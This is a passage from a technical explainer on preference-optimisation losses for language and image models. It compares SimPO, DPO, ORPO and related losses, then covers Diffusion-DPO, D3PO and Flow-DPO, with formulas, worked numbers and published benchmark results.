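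This helps explain why SimPO's two components did not consistently improve DPO in the ablations. In DPO, the reference model already offsets part of the length effect. It also supplies a margin, and adding $\gamma = 1$ only raises every pair's margin by 1, from −3.9 to −2.9 for this pair.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) tested adding a margin and length normalisation to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell steadily as the margin increased. Length normalisation raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 57.8% to 61.4% with Llama-3-70B. The model itself generated the answers in each pair, and the reward model ArmoRM labelled them. Meng and colleagues had linked the benefit of length normalisation to pairs with longer winners. That would explain this gain only if ArmoRM also favoured long answers.

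### SimPO's margin as an imaginary reference model

Zhao and colleagues also read the comparison the other way round. They describe SimPO as length-normalised DPO with an imaginary reference model, $\pi_\gamma$, which ranks every pair correctly by the same amount:

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\gamma(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\gamma(y_l \mid x) = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, a typical token in the winner is 1.65 times as probable under this model as one in the loser. No such model exists for some datasets. Suppose the pairs for one prompt show A beating B, B beating C, and A beating C. The pair of A and C requires their average log-probabilities per token to differ by 0.5, but the other two pairs together require a difference of 1.0. SimPO can still train on these pairs, but the interpretation works only for simpler data, such as a single pair per prompt.

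The interpretation suggests a compromise between the two margins:

$$\text{margin} = \alpha\beta\left(\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right) + (1-\alpha)\gamma$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives length-normalised DPO, and setting it to 0 gives SimPO. For the worked pair, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a margin of 0.15, halfway between −0.7 and 1. Zhao and colleagues found that a value between 0 and 1 worked best. Compared with length-normalised DPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.3% to 47.5% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but only from 61.4% to 61.9% with Llama-3-70B.

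### Four losses with a likelihood term

Several losses dropped the reference model before SimPO did. RRHF (rank responses to align language models with human feedback) and SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) date from 2023. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) followed in 2024. The table gives the forms that Meng and colleagues compared with SimPO. In it, $\ell$ is an answer's total log-probability under the trained model, $\bar p$ is its average per token, and $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and loser.

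| Loss | Formula for one pair |
|---|---|
| RRHF | $\max(0,\; \bar p_l - \bar p_w) - \lambda\, \ell_w$ |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\; \delta - \ell_w + \ell_l) - \lambda\, \ell_w$ |
| CPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta \ell_w - \beta \ell_l) - \lambda\, \ell_w$ |
| ORPO | $-\bar p_w - \lambda \log \sigma(o_w - o_l)$, where $o = \log \dfrac{e^{\bar p}}{1 - e^{\bar p}}$ |

RRHF compares average log-probabilities per token, as SimPO does. In the worked pair, the winner's average is −1.5 and the loser's is −1.3, so RRHF's ranking term is 0.2. The term is zero once the winner's average reaches the loser's. SLiC-HF compares total log-probabilities and requires the winner's to exceed the loser's by at least $\delta$. In both losses, a pair that meets the requirement stops contributing to the ranking gradient, whereas DPO and SimPO keep widening the gap.

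CPO, which was tested on machine translation, has the same logistic form as DPO. If its likelihood term were removed, it would be SimPO without length normalisation or a margin. It uses total log-probabilities, not per-token averages, so it is prone to length bias. Mistral-Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 48% longer after training with CPO than with SimPO.

ORPO turns each average log-probability into a typical token probability and compares the odds. In the worked pair, the typical probabilities are 22% and 27%, so the odds are 0.29 and 0.37 and the ranking term is 0.83 before weighting. Zhao and colleagues show that this term approximates a comparison of average log-probabilities in which each pair has its own $\beta$ of $1/(1 - e^{\bar p_l})$, which is 1.37 here. ORPO is therefore close to SimPO with a smaller $\beta$, no margin and an added likelihood term.

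All four losses include the winner's log-probability, which developers can also add to DPO. This term anchors the losses without a reference model. In ORPO it also replaces supervised fine-tuning, so developers can apply the loss directly to a raw model, though Meng and colleagues got better results when they started from a fine-tuned one.

The likelihood term in RRHF can easily dominate. The smallest $\lambda$ that Meng and colleagues tried was 0.1. At that value, the formula as written multiplies the gradient of each winning token in the worked pair by 0.1 for likelihood and by $1/40 = 0.025$ for ranking, so RRHF with these settings mostly imitates the winners.

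Results for Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM labels show a trade-off between chat and mathematics:

| Loss | Reference model | Likelihood term | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| RRHF | No | Yes | 37.9% | 58.7% |
| SLiC-HF | No | Yes | 33.9% | 68.2% |
| CPO | No | Yes | 34.1% | 67.8% |
| ORPO | No | Yes | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| DPO | Yes | No | 48.2% | 54.5% |
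| SimPO | No | No | 53.7% | 55.7% |

SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, but their chat scores were at least 10 points below DPO's. RRHF did poorly in both mathematics and chat. DPO lost slightly more mathematical ability than SimPO, so its reference model did not protect that ability. Meng and colleagues did not try a likelihood weight $\lambda$ below 0.1 for RRHF or SLiC-HF, and they fixed it at 1 for CPO, so a lower weight might give a better balance between mathematics and chat.

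Zhao and colleagues saw the same drop in chat quality when they added a likelihood term to length-normalised DPO. The length-controlled win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by one point with Llama-3-70B. Combining a reference model with a likelihood term therefore did not prevent the drop.

### Drift without a reference model

Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the model close to its starting point, so it could in principle move far away. Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model and found it fairly small. They credit low learning rates, varied preference data and the ability of large language models to learn new material without forgetting the old. Raising $\beta$ reduced the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, but more for DPO. On Mistral-Base, a smaller $\beta$ gave more divergence and a higher win rate, which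 suggests that staying close to a weak starting model has little value.

Meng and colleagues calculated the divergence on winning answers from held-out pairs instead of the trained model's own answers, so their measurement can miss probability that has moved to outputs outside the pairs.

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" acknowledges that SimPO could reach a low loss while its outputs degenerate, but reports no such collapse in well-tuned runs. The tuning has to be careful, since doubling the learning rate made Llama-3-8B-Instruct lose much of its mathematical ability. SimPO has no explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the learning rate was limiting that drift.

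### The link to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

DPO follows from an objective with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive a similar result for losses without a reference model. Their starting objective replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

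The steps are the same as for DPO. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so the reward is $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a constant for the prompt. That constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model and leaves

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

An entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. Suppose a good answer has reward 1 and a bad one reward 0, and the real reference model gives the good answer a probability of 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the best model under the KL penalty gives it 23%. With $\alpha = 1$, the best model under the entropy bonus gives it 73%, because the real reference model has no influence on the result.

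The derivation does not produce SimPO's length normalisation or its margin, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions. Length normalisation also conflicts with the derivation, because dividing $\alpha$ by each answer's length gives the winner and loser different constants, which no longer cancel. The theory therefore supports a loss on total log-probabilities with neither addition, although length normalisation was the component that mattered most in the SimPO ablations.

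#### Online reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün then tested the underlying objective directly, using reinforcement learning in which the model wrote new answers throughout training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and others used a length-normalised entropy bonus at one of six strengths. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

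At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which worked well with the KL penalty, every model with an entropy bonus over-optimised the reward model. Lowering the rate to $10^{-7}$ stabilised the smallest and largest models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and never improved on its starting point. The smallest model did about as well at $10^{-7}$ without an entropy bonus, so its stability came from the lower learning rate.

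The KL penalty grows as the model moves away from its reference copy, so it increasingly discourages further movement. The entropy bonus instead grows as the model's answers become less probable, which adds reward to an answer whose quality may be falling. The bonus rose in the runs that failed and shrank in the stable ones. Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the bonus's sign, which stabilised the smallest model at $10^{-6}$ but did not stabilise the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

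#### SimPO on the same task

The team also trained the 1-billion-parameter model with SimPO on fixed pairs. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suited DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made the over-optimisation worse. SimPO worked well at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. They conclude that, with fixed pairs, a reference model may mainly provide a bounded margin, because the reference log-ratios stayed within a fairly narrow range during DPO training. But they plotted batch averages, which vary much less than the values for single pairs, so the plot gives little evidence about whether one margin could suit every pair.

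They also suggest that a reference model may give easy pairs smaller margins and hard pairs larger ones. The formula for $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ implies the opposite if a hard pair is one that the reference model ranks wrongly, since its margin is then negative. DPO therefore requires a smaller lead on such pairs than on those the reference model ranks correctly, whereas SimPO requires the same lead on every pair.

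The experiments cover one task and one family of small models, with a single run per setting. Çağatan and Akgün describe their explanation as correlational, and they could not reproduce DPO's usual results on a second dataset. Still, the failures with online training are evidence against using entropy as a general substitute for a reference model.

### Confident factual errors

Drift can also affect how certain a model is about its answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five raw language models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. The team counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. The raw models made between 38 and 104 each, and the chat versions between 560 and 2,061. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but when the team removed it in a follow-up on three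 pairs, the chat versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the raw models.

These comparisons cover all the training between a raw model and its chat version, so they can't isolate the effect of a preference loss. To measure that effect, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO for ten passes over the data. The first pass barely changed the number of confident errors, which went from 1,615 to 1,630. The number then rose to 2,409 after eight passes and was 2,137 after ten, while accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9%. The reference model did not prevent this later rise in confident errors.

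Their explanation fits the idea of a separate margin for each pair. If the reference model has not learned a fact, it may assign similar probabilities to the right and wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is close to zero. The DPO loss then widens the gap between the two probabilities with almost no correction from the reference model, although the trained model has no stored knowledge to support its growing confidence.

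The paper reports that SimPO made 1,687 confident errors and had an accuracy of 45.4%. Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a reference model stabilises training, but the evidence is thin, because DPO, which uses a reference model, made nearly as many confident errors after one pass and considerably more after several.

Their repair uses the reference model to set a limit for each pair as well as a margin. It stops training on a pair once the DPO reward gap reaches a ceiling:

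$$M_{\max} = 3.8\, \exp\left(-\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\log |V|}\right)$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's first-token prediction, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability. After eight passes over the training pairs, the modified loss produced 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than with ordinary DPO, and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. After one pass the reduction was only 2.4%, so the ceiling matters mainly for developers who reuse the same pairs many times.

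### Comparisons by other groups

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several losses on the same kind of data that Meng and colleagues used. Their own method, RainbowPO, combines length normalisation with the mixed margin described above. It also rescales each pair's reward gap according to how uncertain the reference model is about the two texts. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

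| Loss | One pass, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Three passes, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Three passes, Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.0% | 43.7% | 60.1% |
| SimPO | 48.0% | 48.4% | 60.9% |
| RainbowPO | 48.1% | 51.7% | 63.9% |

SimPO gained almost nothing from two further passes, while DPO gained nearly 6 points. After those passes, SimPO led by 4.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but by less than 1 with Llama-3-70B. A comparison limited to one pass therefore exaggerates the advantage of dropping the reference model.

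After one pass, CPO reached 31.9%, while ORPO reached 22.9%, the same as the untrained model. Both scores may partly reflect the settings used, since Zhao and colleagues mention further tuning only for DPO and SimPO in the three-pass comparison. They also had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing their own loss.

RainbowPO's results offer only weak support for mixing the two margins. Removing the mixture lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 50.5% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge but raised it from 63.9% to 64.6% with Llama-3-70B. Removing length normalisation lowered the win rate by about 6 points with either judge. These results all come from one model and one chat benchmark. In the broader comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO and SimPO performed similarly.

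### Which losses developers use

Published recipes from language-model developers have mostly kept the reference model. In Tulu 3's 2024 tests, length-normalised DPO did better than SimPO. In 2025, the open model Olmo 3 still used DPO, and SmolLM 3 used a variant of it called anchored preference optimisation. Dropping the reference model saves little memory if developers compute and store its log-probabilities before training.

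DPO is also no longer always the last stage of training. Huang and colleagues examined a series of Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints that went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each new answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution, and the result is the reward. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can test whether an answer is correct. Preference pairs can also cover tone, clarity and other qualities that only a person or another model can judge.

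## DPO for image diffusion models

Images are another kind of output that people can compare easily but programs judge badly. DPO needs a log-probability for each image, but calculating one with a diffusion model takes too much computation. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proposes Diffusion-DPO, which replaces the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss with four denoising errors. The derivation combines exact steps with approximations.

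### A reward for the whole denoising chain

Let $x$ stand for an image and $c$ for its prompt. The denoising chain runs in $T$ steps from pure noise, $x_T$, to the finished image, $x_0$. At each step the network supplies the mean of a normal distribution, and the model draws the next version from it. Every step therefore has an exact probability density, and the density of a whole chain is a product:

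$$p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) = p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

This resembles the product of token probabilities in a language model, except that countless chains can end in the same image, whereas a written answer has a single sequence of tokens.

Wallace and colleagues avoid summing over these chains by giving a reward $R$ to each whole chain. The reward of an image is then the average of $R$ over the chains that could have produced it. The KL penalty also applies to chains, which makes it at least as large as a penalty on finished images, because two models can produce the same images through different chains.

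The best model for this objective has the same form as in DPO, with chains in place of answers:

$$R(c, x_{0:T}) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Both images in a pair share a prompt, so $\beta \log Z(c)$ cancels again. For one pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T} \mid c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T} \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

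where the average runs over the chains that the trained model could have followed to the two images. Everything up to this point is exact, though for an objective that penalises changes to the chain and not only to the image.

### One random step instead of a thousand

Both models start from the same distribution of noise, so $p(x_T)$ cancels and the log-ratio of a chain is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. The derivation in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) then treats this sum as $T$ times the average over the steps. This is also exact, and it gives each step its own reward gap:

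$$u_t = \beta T \left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}\right]$$

The loss is now $-\log \sigma(\mathbb{E}[u_t])$. Computing it requires all the steps for both images, and $T$ is usually 1,000. It would be much cheaper to pick one step at random, but the average is inside the curved function $-\log \sigma$, so the loss at a random step is not an unbiased estimate of the full loss. It does estimate an upper bound. Because $-\log \sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

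$$-\log \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[u_t]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(u_t)\big]$$

Diffusion-DPO minimises the right-hand side. Suppose a chain has only two steps, with gaps of 4 and −2. The average gap is 1, so the left-hand side is 0.31. The losses of the two steps are 0.02 and 2.13, so the right-hand side, their average, is 1.07. A low bound guarantees a low loss, but the bound can be high just because the gaps differ between steps. Minimising it pushes every step to favour the winner, although the judge saw only the finished images. The next section covers attempts to assign credit to each step separately.

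### Noising in place of the model's own chain

A stored image doesn't show which denoising chains the trained model could have followed to reach it, and it may have come from a different model. Diffusion-DPO therefore uses the noising process from ordinary diffusion training, which can turn the finished image directly into its noisy version at any step $t$, where a share $\alpha_t$ of the image remains.

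This swap is an approximation. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) makes it after applying Jensen's inequality and *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes it before, but both orders give the same kind of loss. The swap would be exact if the model reversed the noising process perfectly, because the two kinds of chain would then have the same distribution. Real models reverse it only approximately, and preference training can move them further from the process they learned to reverse. After the swap, the right-hand side is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original loss.

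The next part is exact under one assumption. Once $x_0$ and $x_t$ are known, the noising process gives a normal distribution $q$ for $x_{t-1}$. Averaging a step's log-ratio over $q$ produces a difference between two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

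Li and colleagues assume that $q$ and both models share the same variance $g_t^2$ at each step. The KL divergence between two such normal distributions is the squared distance between their means, divided by $2g_t^2$. Each model computes its mean from the noise it predicts, so this distance depends only on the error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \frac{g_t^2}{2(1-\alpha_t^2)}\, \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

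The fraction in front depends on the noise level. In practice, developers replace it with a constant $\lambda$, as they do in ordinary diffusion training. This simplification does not follow from the derivation.

Let $e$ be a squared denoising error, with a superscript for the winner or loser and a subscript for the model. With $\bar\beta = \beta T \lambda$ as the combined scale, the final loss is

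$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\bar\beta\,\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big]$$

One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a preference pair and choose a noise level $t$ at random.
2. Add noise at that level to both images.
3. Let the trained model and the reference model each predict the noise in both.
4. Compute the loss from the four errors and update the trained model.

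The formula has a minus sign in front of $\bar\beta$ because it uses lower error as a proxy for higher probability. Sign errors are easy to make here, and a quick way to check a printed version is to set the trained model equal to the reference model, which must give a gap of 0 and a loss of 0.693. The last formula in *Direct Unlearning Optimization* fails this test because it adds the reference model's error on the loser instead of subtracting it.

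### One pair in numbers, and the large scale

In this illustrative example, the combined scale is 2,000.

| | Error now | Error under the reference model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1000 | 0.1002 | −0.0002 |
| Loser | 0.1200 | 0.1199 | +0.0001 |

The difference between the two changes is −0.0003, and multiplying it by −2,000 gives a reward gap of 0.6. The implied chance that a judge prefers the winner is $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%, and the loss is 0.437. As with language models, the loss depends only on this difference, so it can fall even when both errors rise.

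A scale of 2,000 is far larger than the 0.1 common for language models. It has to be this large because training barely changes the errors, by 0.2% or less in the example. At a scale of 2,000, a reward gap of 1 requires the two changes to differ by 0.0005. At a scale of 0.1, they would have to differ by 10. The winner's error can fall by at most 0.1002, so the loser's error would have to grow to more than 80 times its present size. The gradient weight would stay close to 0.5 for most of that growth, and training would ruin the model long before the weight began to shrink.

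The size of the number also depends on its units. One step represents the whole chain, so the scale contains the factor $T$. The errors in the example are also averages over all the numbers that make up an image, whereas a log-probability sums contributions from each. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image of $64 \times 64 \times 4 = 16{,}384$ numbers, so a scale of 2,000 on the average error is equivalent to a scale of 0.12 on the total.

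Li and colleagues mention a typical scale of 2,500 and object that it is far beyond the range for language models. Given the difference in units, the raw numbers say little, but the objection has a practical side. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\bar\beta\, \sigma(-u)\, \nabla_\theta\big(e^w_\theta - e^l_\theta\big)\Big]$$

where $u$ is the reward gap. Each update is ordinary diffusion training on the winner and its reverse on the loser, multiplied by a factor that is about 700 in the example. A developer who raises $\bar\beta$ to keep the model closer to its reference copy also makes this factor larger for every pair that the model hasn't yet learned to rank. According to Li and colleagues, existing methods stay stable only with tiny learning rates, such as $10^{-8}$, and a cap on the size of the gradient.

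### The Pick-a-Pic data

Diffusion-DPO needed a large set of image pairs with human labels, and one had become available a few months earlier. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected these pairs through a free web application for generating images. A user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks the better one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again until they change the prompt. A good image can therefore win several pairs in a row.

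The team found users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They argue that people who want an image for themselves are better judges than paid workers, who don't know what the prompt's writer had in mind. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team banned those who chose implausibly fast. The team also tried showing four images at once, and two images without the option of a tie, but two images with ties gave the best agreement between users and kept them most engaged.

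Kirstain and colleagues trained on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The second version of the dataset, which most later work uses, has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts according to *FestDPO* (2026), or about 14 per prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and several variants of the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

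The application also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Users usually preferred a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3 in pairs from one SDXL variant, and they usually preferred images from Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to those from Stable Diffusion 2.1. A label may therefore reflect the model and settings behind an image as much as its content. Most of the pairs are also off-policy for any particular model being trained.

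Predicting these choices is hard. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to judge the test pairs, and they scored 68.0% under a rule that gives half a point when only one side declares a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8%. PickScore, a reward model the team trained on the data in under an hour, scored 70.5%. The outside judges may have done worse because they didn't know what the user wanted, but tastes also differ. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a later variant of the DPO objective for diffusion models that learns a representation of each user's taste from a few pairs, so one model can serve users who disagree.

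### Early results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and the base version of SDXL (2023). In their human evaluation, people preferred images from the fine-tuned SDXL to those from both the original base model and the full SDXL system, which adds a second network to refine the details. In another experiment, they replaced the human labels with labels from scoring models and achieved comparable results. This is plausible given PickScore's accuracy, but a model trained on such labels inherits the scorer's biases. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes gives an attractive image a higher score than one that follows the prompt.

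Li and colleagues later compared the original models with versions trained by Diffusion-DPO and versions trained by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images. They used three scores that predict human preferences. The table gives the average scores for the 500 test prompts from Pick-a-Pic.

| Model | Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.2075 | 0.2677 | 3.71 |
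| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fine-tuning on winners | 0.2137 | 0.2778 | 4.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2119 | 0.2723 | 4.38 |
| SDXL | None | 0.2229 | 0.2805 | 6.66 |
| SDXL | Fine-tuning on winners | 0.2171 | 0.2768 | 6.01 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2271 | 0.2868 | 7.16 |

Diffusion-DPO improved both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on every score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, training the model to imitate the winning images worked better on all three scores in the table, on three further measures and on two other sets of prompts. On SDXL, imitation produced worse images than the original model did.

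Data quality is probably the reason. Many winners in Pick-a-Pic are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce, so copying them helps, but many are worse than what SDXL already produces. Diffusion-DPO learns from the difference between winner and loser, so it can improve a model that is already better than both. The SDXL result is the clearest evidence here for training on pairs, though it applies only to the stronger model.

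The PickScore gains look tiny because of the score's scale. CLIP models, on which PickScore is based, multiply such values by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so a gain of 0.0042 on SDXL corresponds to a reward gap of 0.42, or roughly a 60% chance of beating the original model's image. PickScore was trained on the same data as the fine-tuned models, so it partly measures how well they fit that data. The HPS scores, which are based on other collections of human choices, show the same pattern. Li and colleagues ran this comparison to support their own loss, which scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on nearly every measure.

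Fine-tuning can also be compared with selecting the best of several images, which requires no further training of the model. Kirstain and colleagues generated many images per prompt, with different starting noise and slight changes to the wording, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred it to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Selection takes many times more computation for each image kept, whereas a fine-tuned model needs no more computation per image than the original.

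Stability AI soon applied Diffusion-DPO to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3, which outperformed OpenAI's DALL-E 3 on GenEval, a benchmark for text-to-image models. Liu and colleagues call this step pivotal in their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*. But Stable Diffusion 3 also had a new architecture, so its benchmark results don't show how much the preference training contributed.

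### D3PO and the model's own sampling chain

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) solved the problem of the unknown chain differently. Its method, D3PO (direct preference for denoising diffusion policy optimisation), generates new images during training and stores every intermediate version, so it doesn't need the noising process as a substitute for the chain.

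D3PO treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step the model sees the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its decision is the next, cleaner version. The loss compares the same step in the two chains:

$$L_t = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}\right)\right]$$

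These log-ratios are exact. Suppose a single pixel moved to 0.50 in a step with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reference model's mean for that step is 0.40, and the trained model's is 0.42. The log-ratio is $(0.10^2 - 0.08^2)/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 0.18$, so the step is 1.2 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model.

Working one step at a time also saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that applying DPO to a complete chain of 20 to 50 steps would take over 100 GB of GPU memory, because the gradients for each intermediate image take about 6 GB.

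D3PO makes other approximations. It assumes that if a person prefers an image, every step that led to it was better than the corresponding step in the other chain. Its derivation also omits the normalising constant from the formula for the best decision. That constant depends on the current noisy image, so it cancels at the first step if both chains start from the same noise. At later steps the noisy images differ, so the constants generally differ too, and the loss omits this difference.

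Yang and colleagues first tested D3PO on goals that a program can measure, such as a small file size or a high score from an aesthetics model. D3PO used only the ranking of the two images in each pair, while three competing methods used the scores themselves. Training ran for 400 rounds of 80 images each, mostly with Stable Diffusion 1.5. D3PO performed nearly as well as the other methods.

The team then used human judgements for faults that no reliable program could detect at the time. People marked deformed hands in 1,000 images per round, and after five rounds the model generated normal hands more often. To improve the match between image and prompt, 16 people compared pairs of images for 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Other raters then judged images from four models on 300 new prompts. They preferred D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a method that weights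 its training images by reward, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for fine-tuning on the preferred images.

The prompt experiment needed about 40,000 comparisons, all on images from one model. Diffusion-DPO can reuse Pick-a-Pic for any new model, but D3PO can't, because the dataset contains no denoising chains. A separate reward model would avoid much of this labelling. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models* points out that such a model can score images for new prompts and be reused over several rounds of training. But D3PO's on-policy pairs show the current model's faults, which matters when the goal is to remove a particular one, such as extra fingers.

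In the experiments with human labels, the model from each round also became the reference model for the next. The loss therefore limits the model's drift within each round but not its total drift over all rounds.

### Velocity errors for flow models

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, are flow models, which follow a fixed path from noise to image. The Diffusion-DPO derivation fails for these models because it uses the log-ratio of each step, which has no meaning when the steps aren't random.

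Li and colleagues restore the randomness by using a random process that has the same distribution of noisy images as the flow model at every time $t$. Such a process exists for any flow model. Its steps approximately follow normal distributions whose means depend on the predicted velocity, so the derivation continues as before. The match is exact in continuous time but approximate when the process is divided into steps.

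Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, take a shorter route. They replace each noise error in the Diffusion-DPO loss with $(1-t)^2$ times the velocity error, which gives

$$L_{\text{Flow-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta_t}{2}\big[(d^w_\theta - d^w_{\text{ref}}) - (d^l_\theta - d^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\right)\right], \qquad \beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$$

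where $d$ is a squared velocity error. The two derivations give different weights to different noise levels but use the same four errors. In practice, both teams replace the weight with a constant.

Liu and colleagues tested whether this replacement matters by fine-tuning a video generator on pairs labelled by VideoReward, their own reward model. They then used VideoReward to compare the fine-tuned model's videos with the original model's. The first three columns give win rates on one set of prompts, and the last gives the total score on VBench, an independent video benchmark.

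| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match with prompt | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$ | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant $\beta$ | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.4 |

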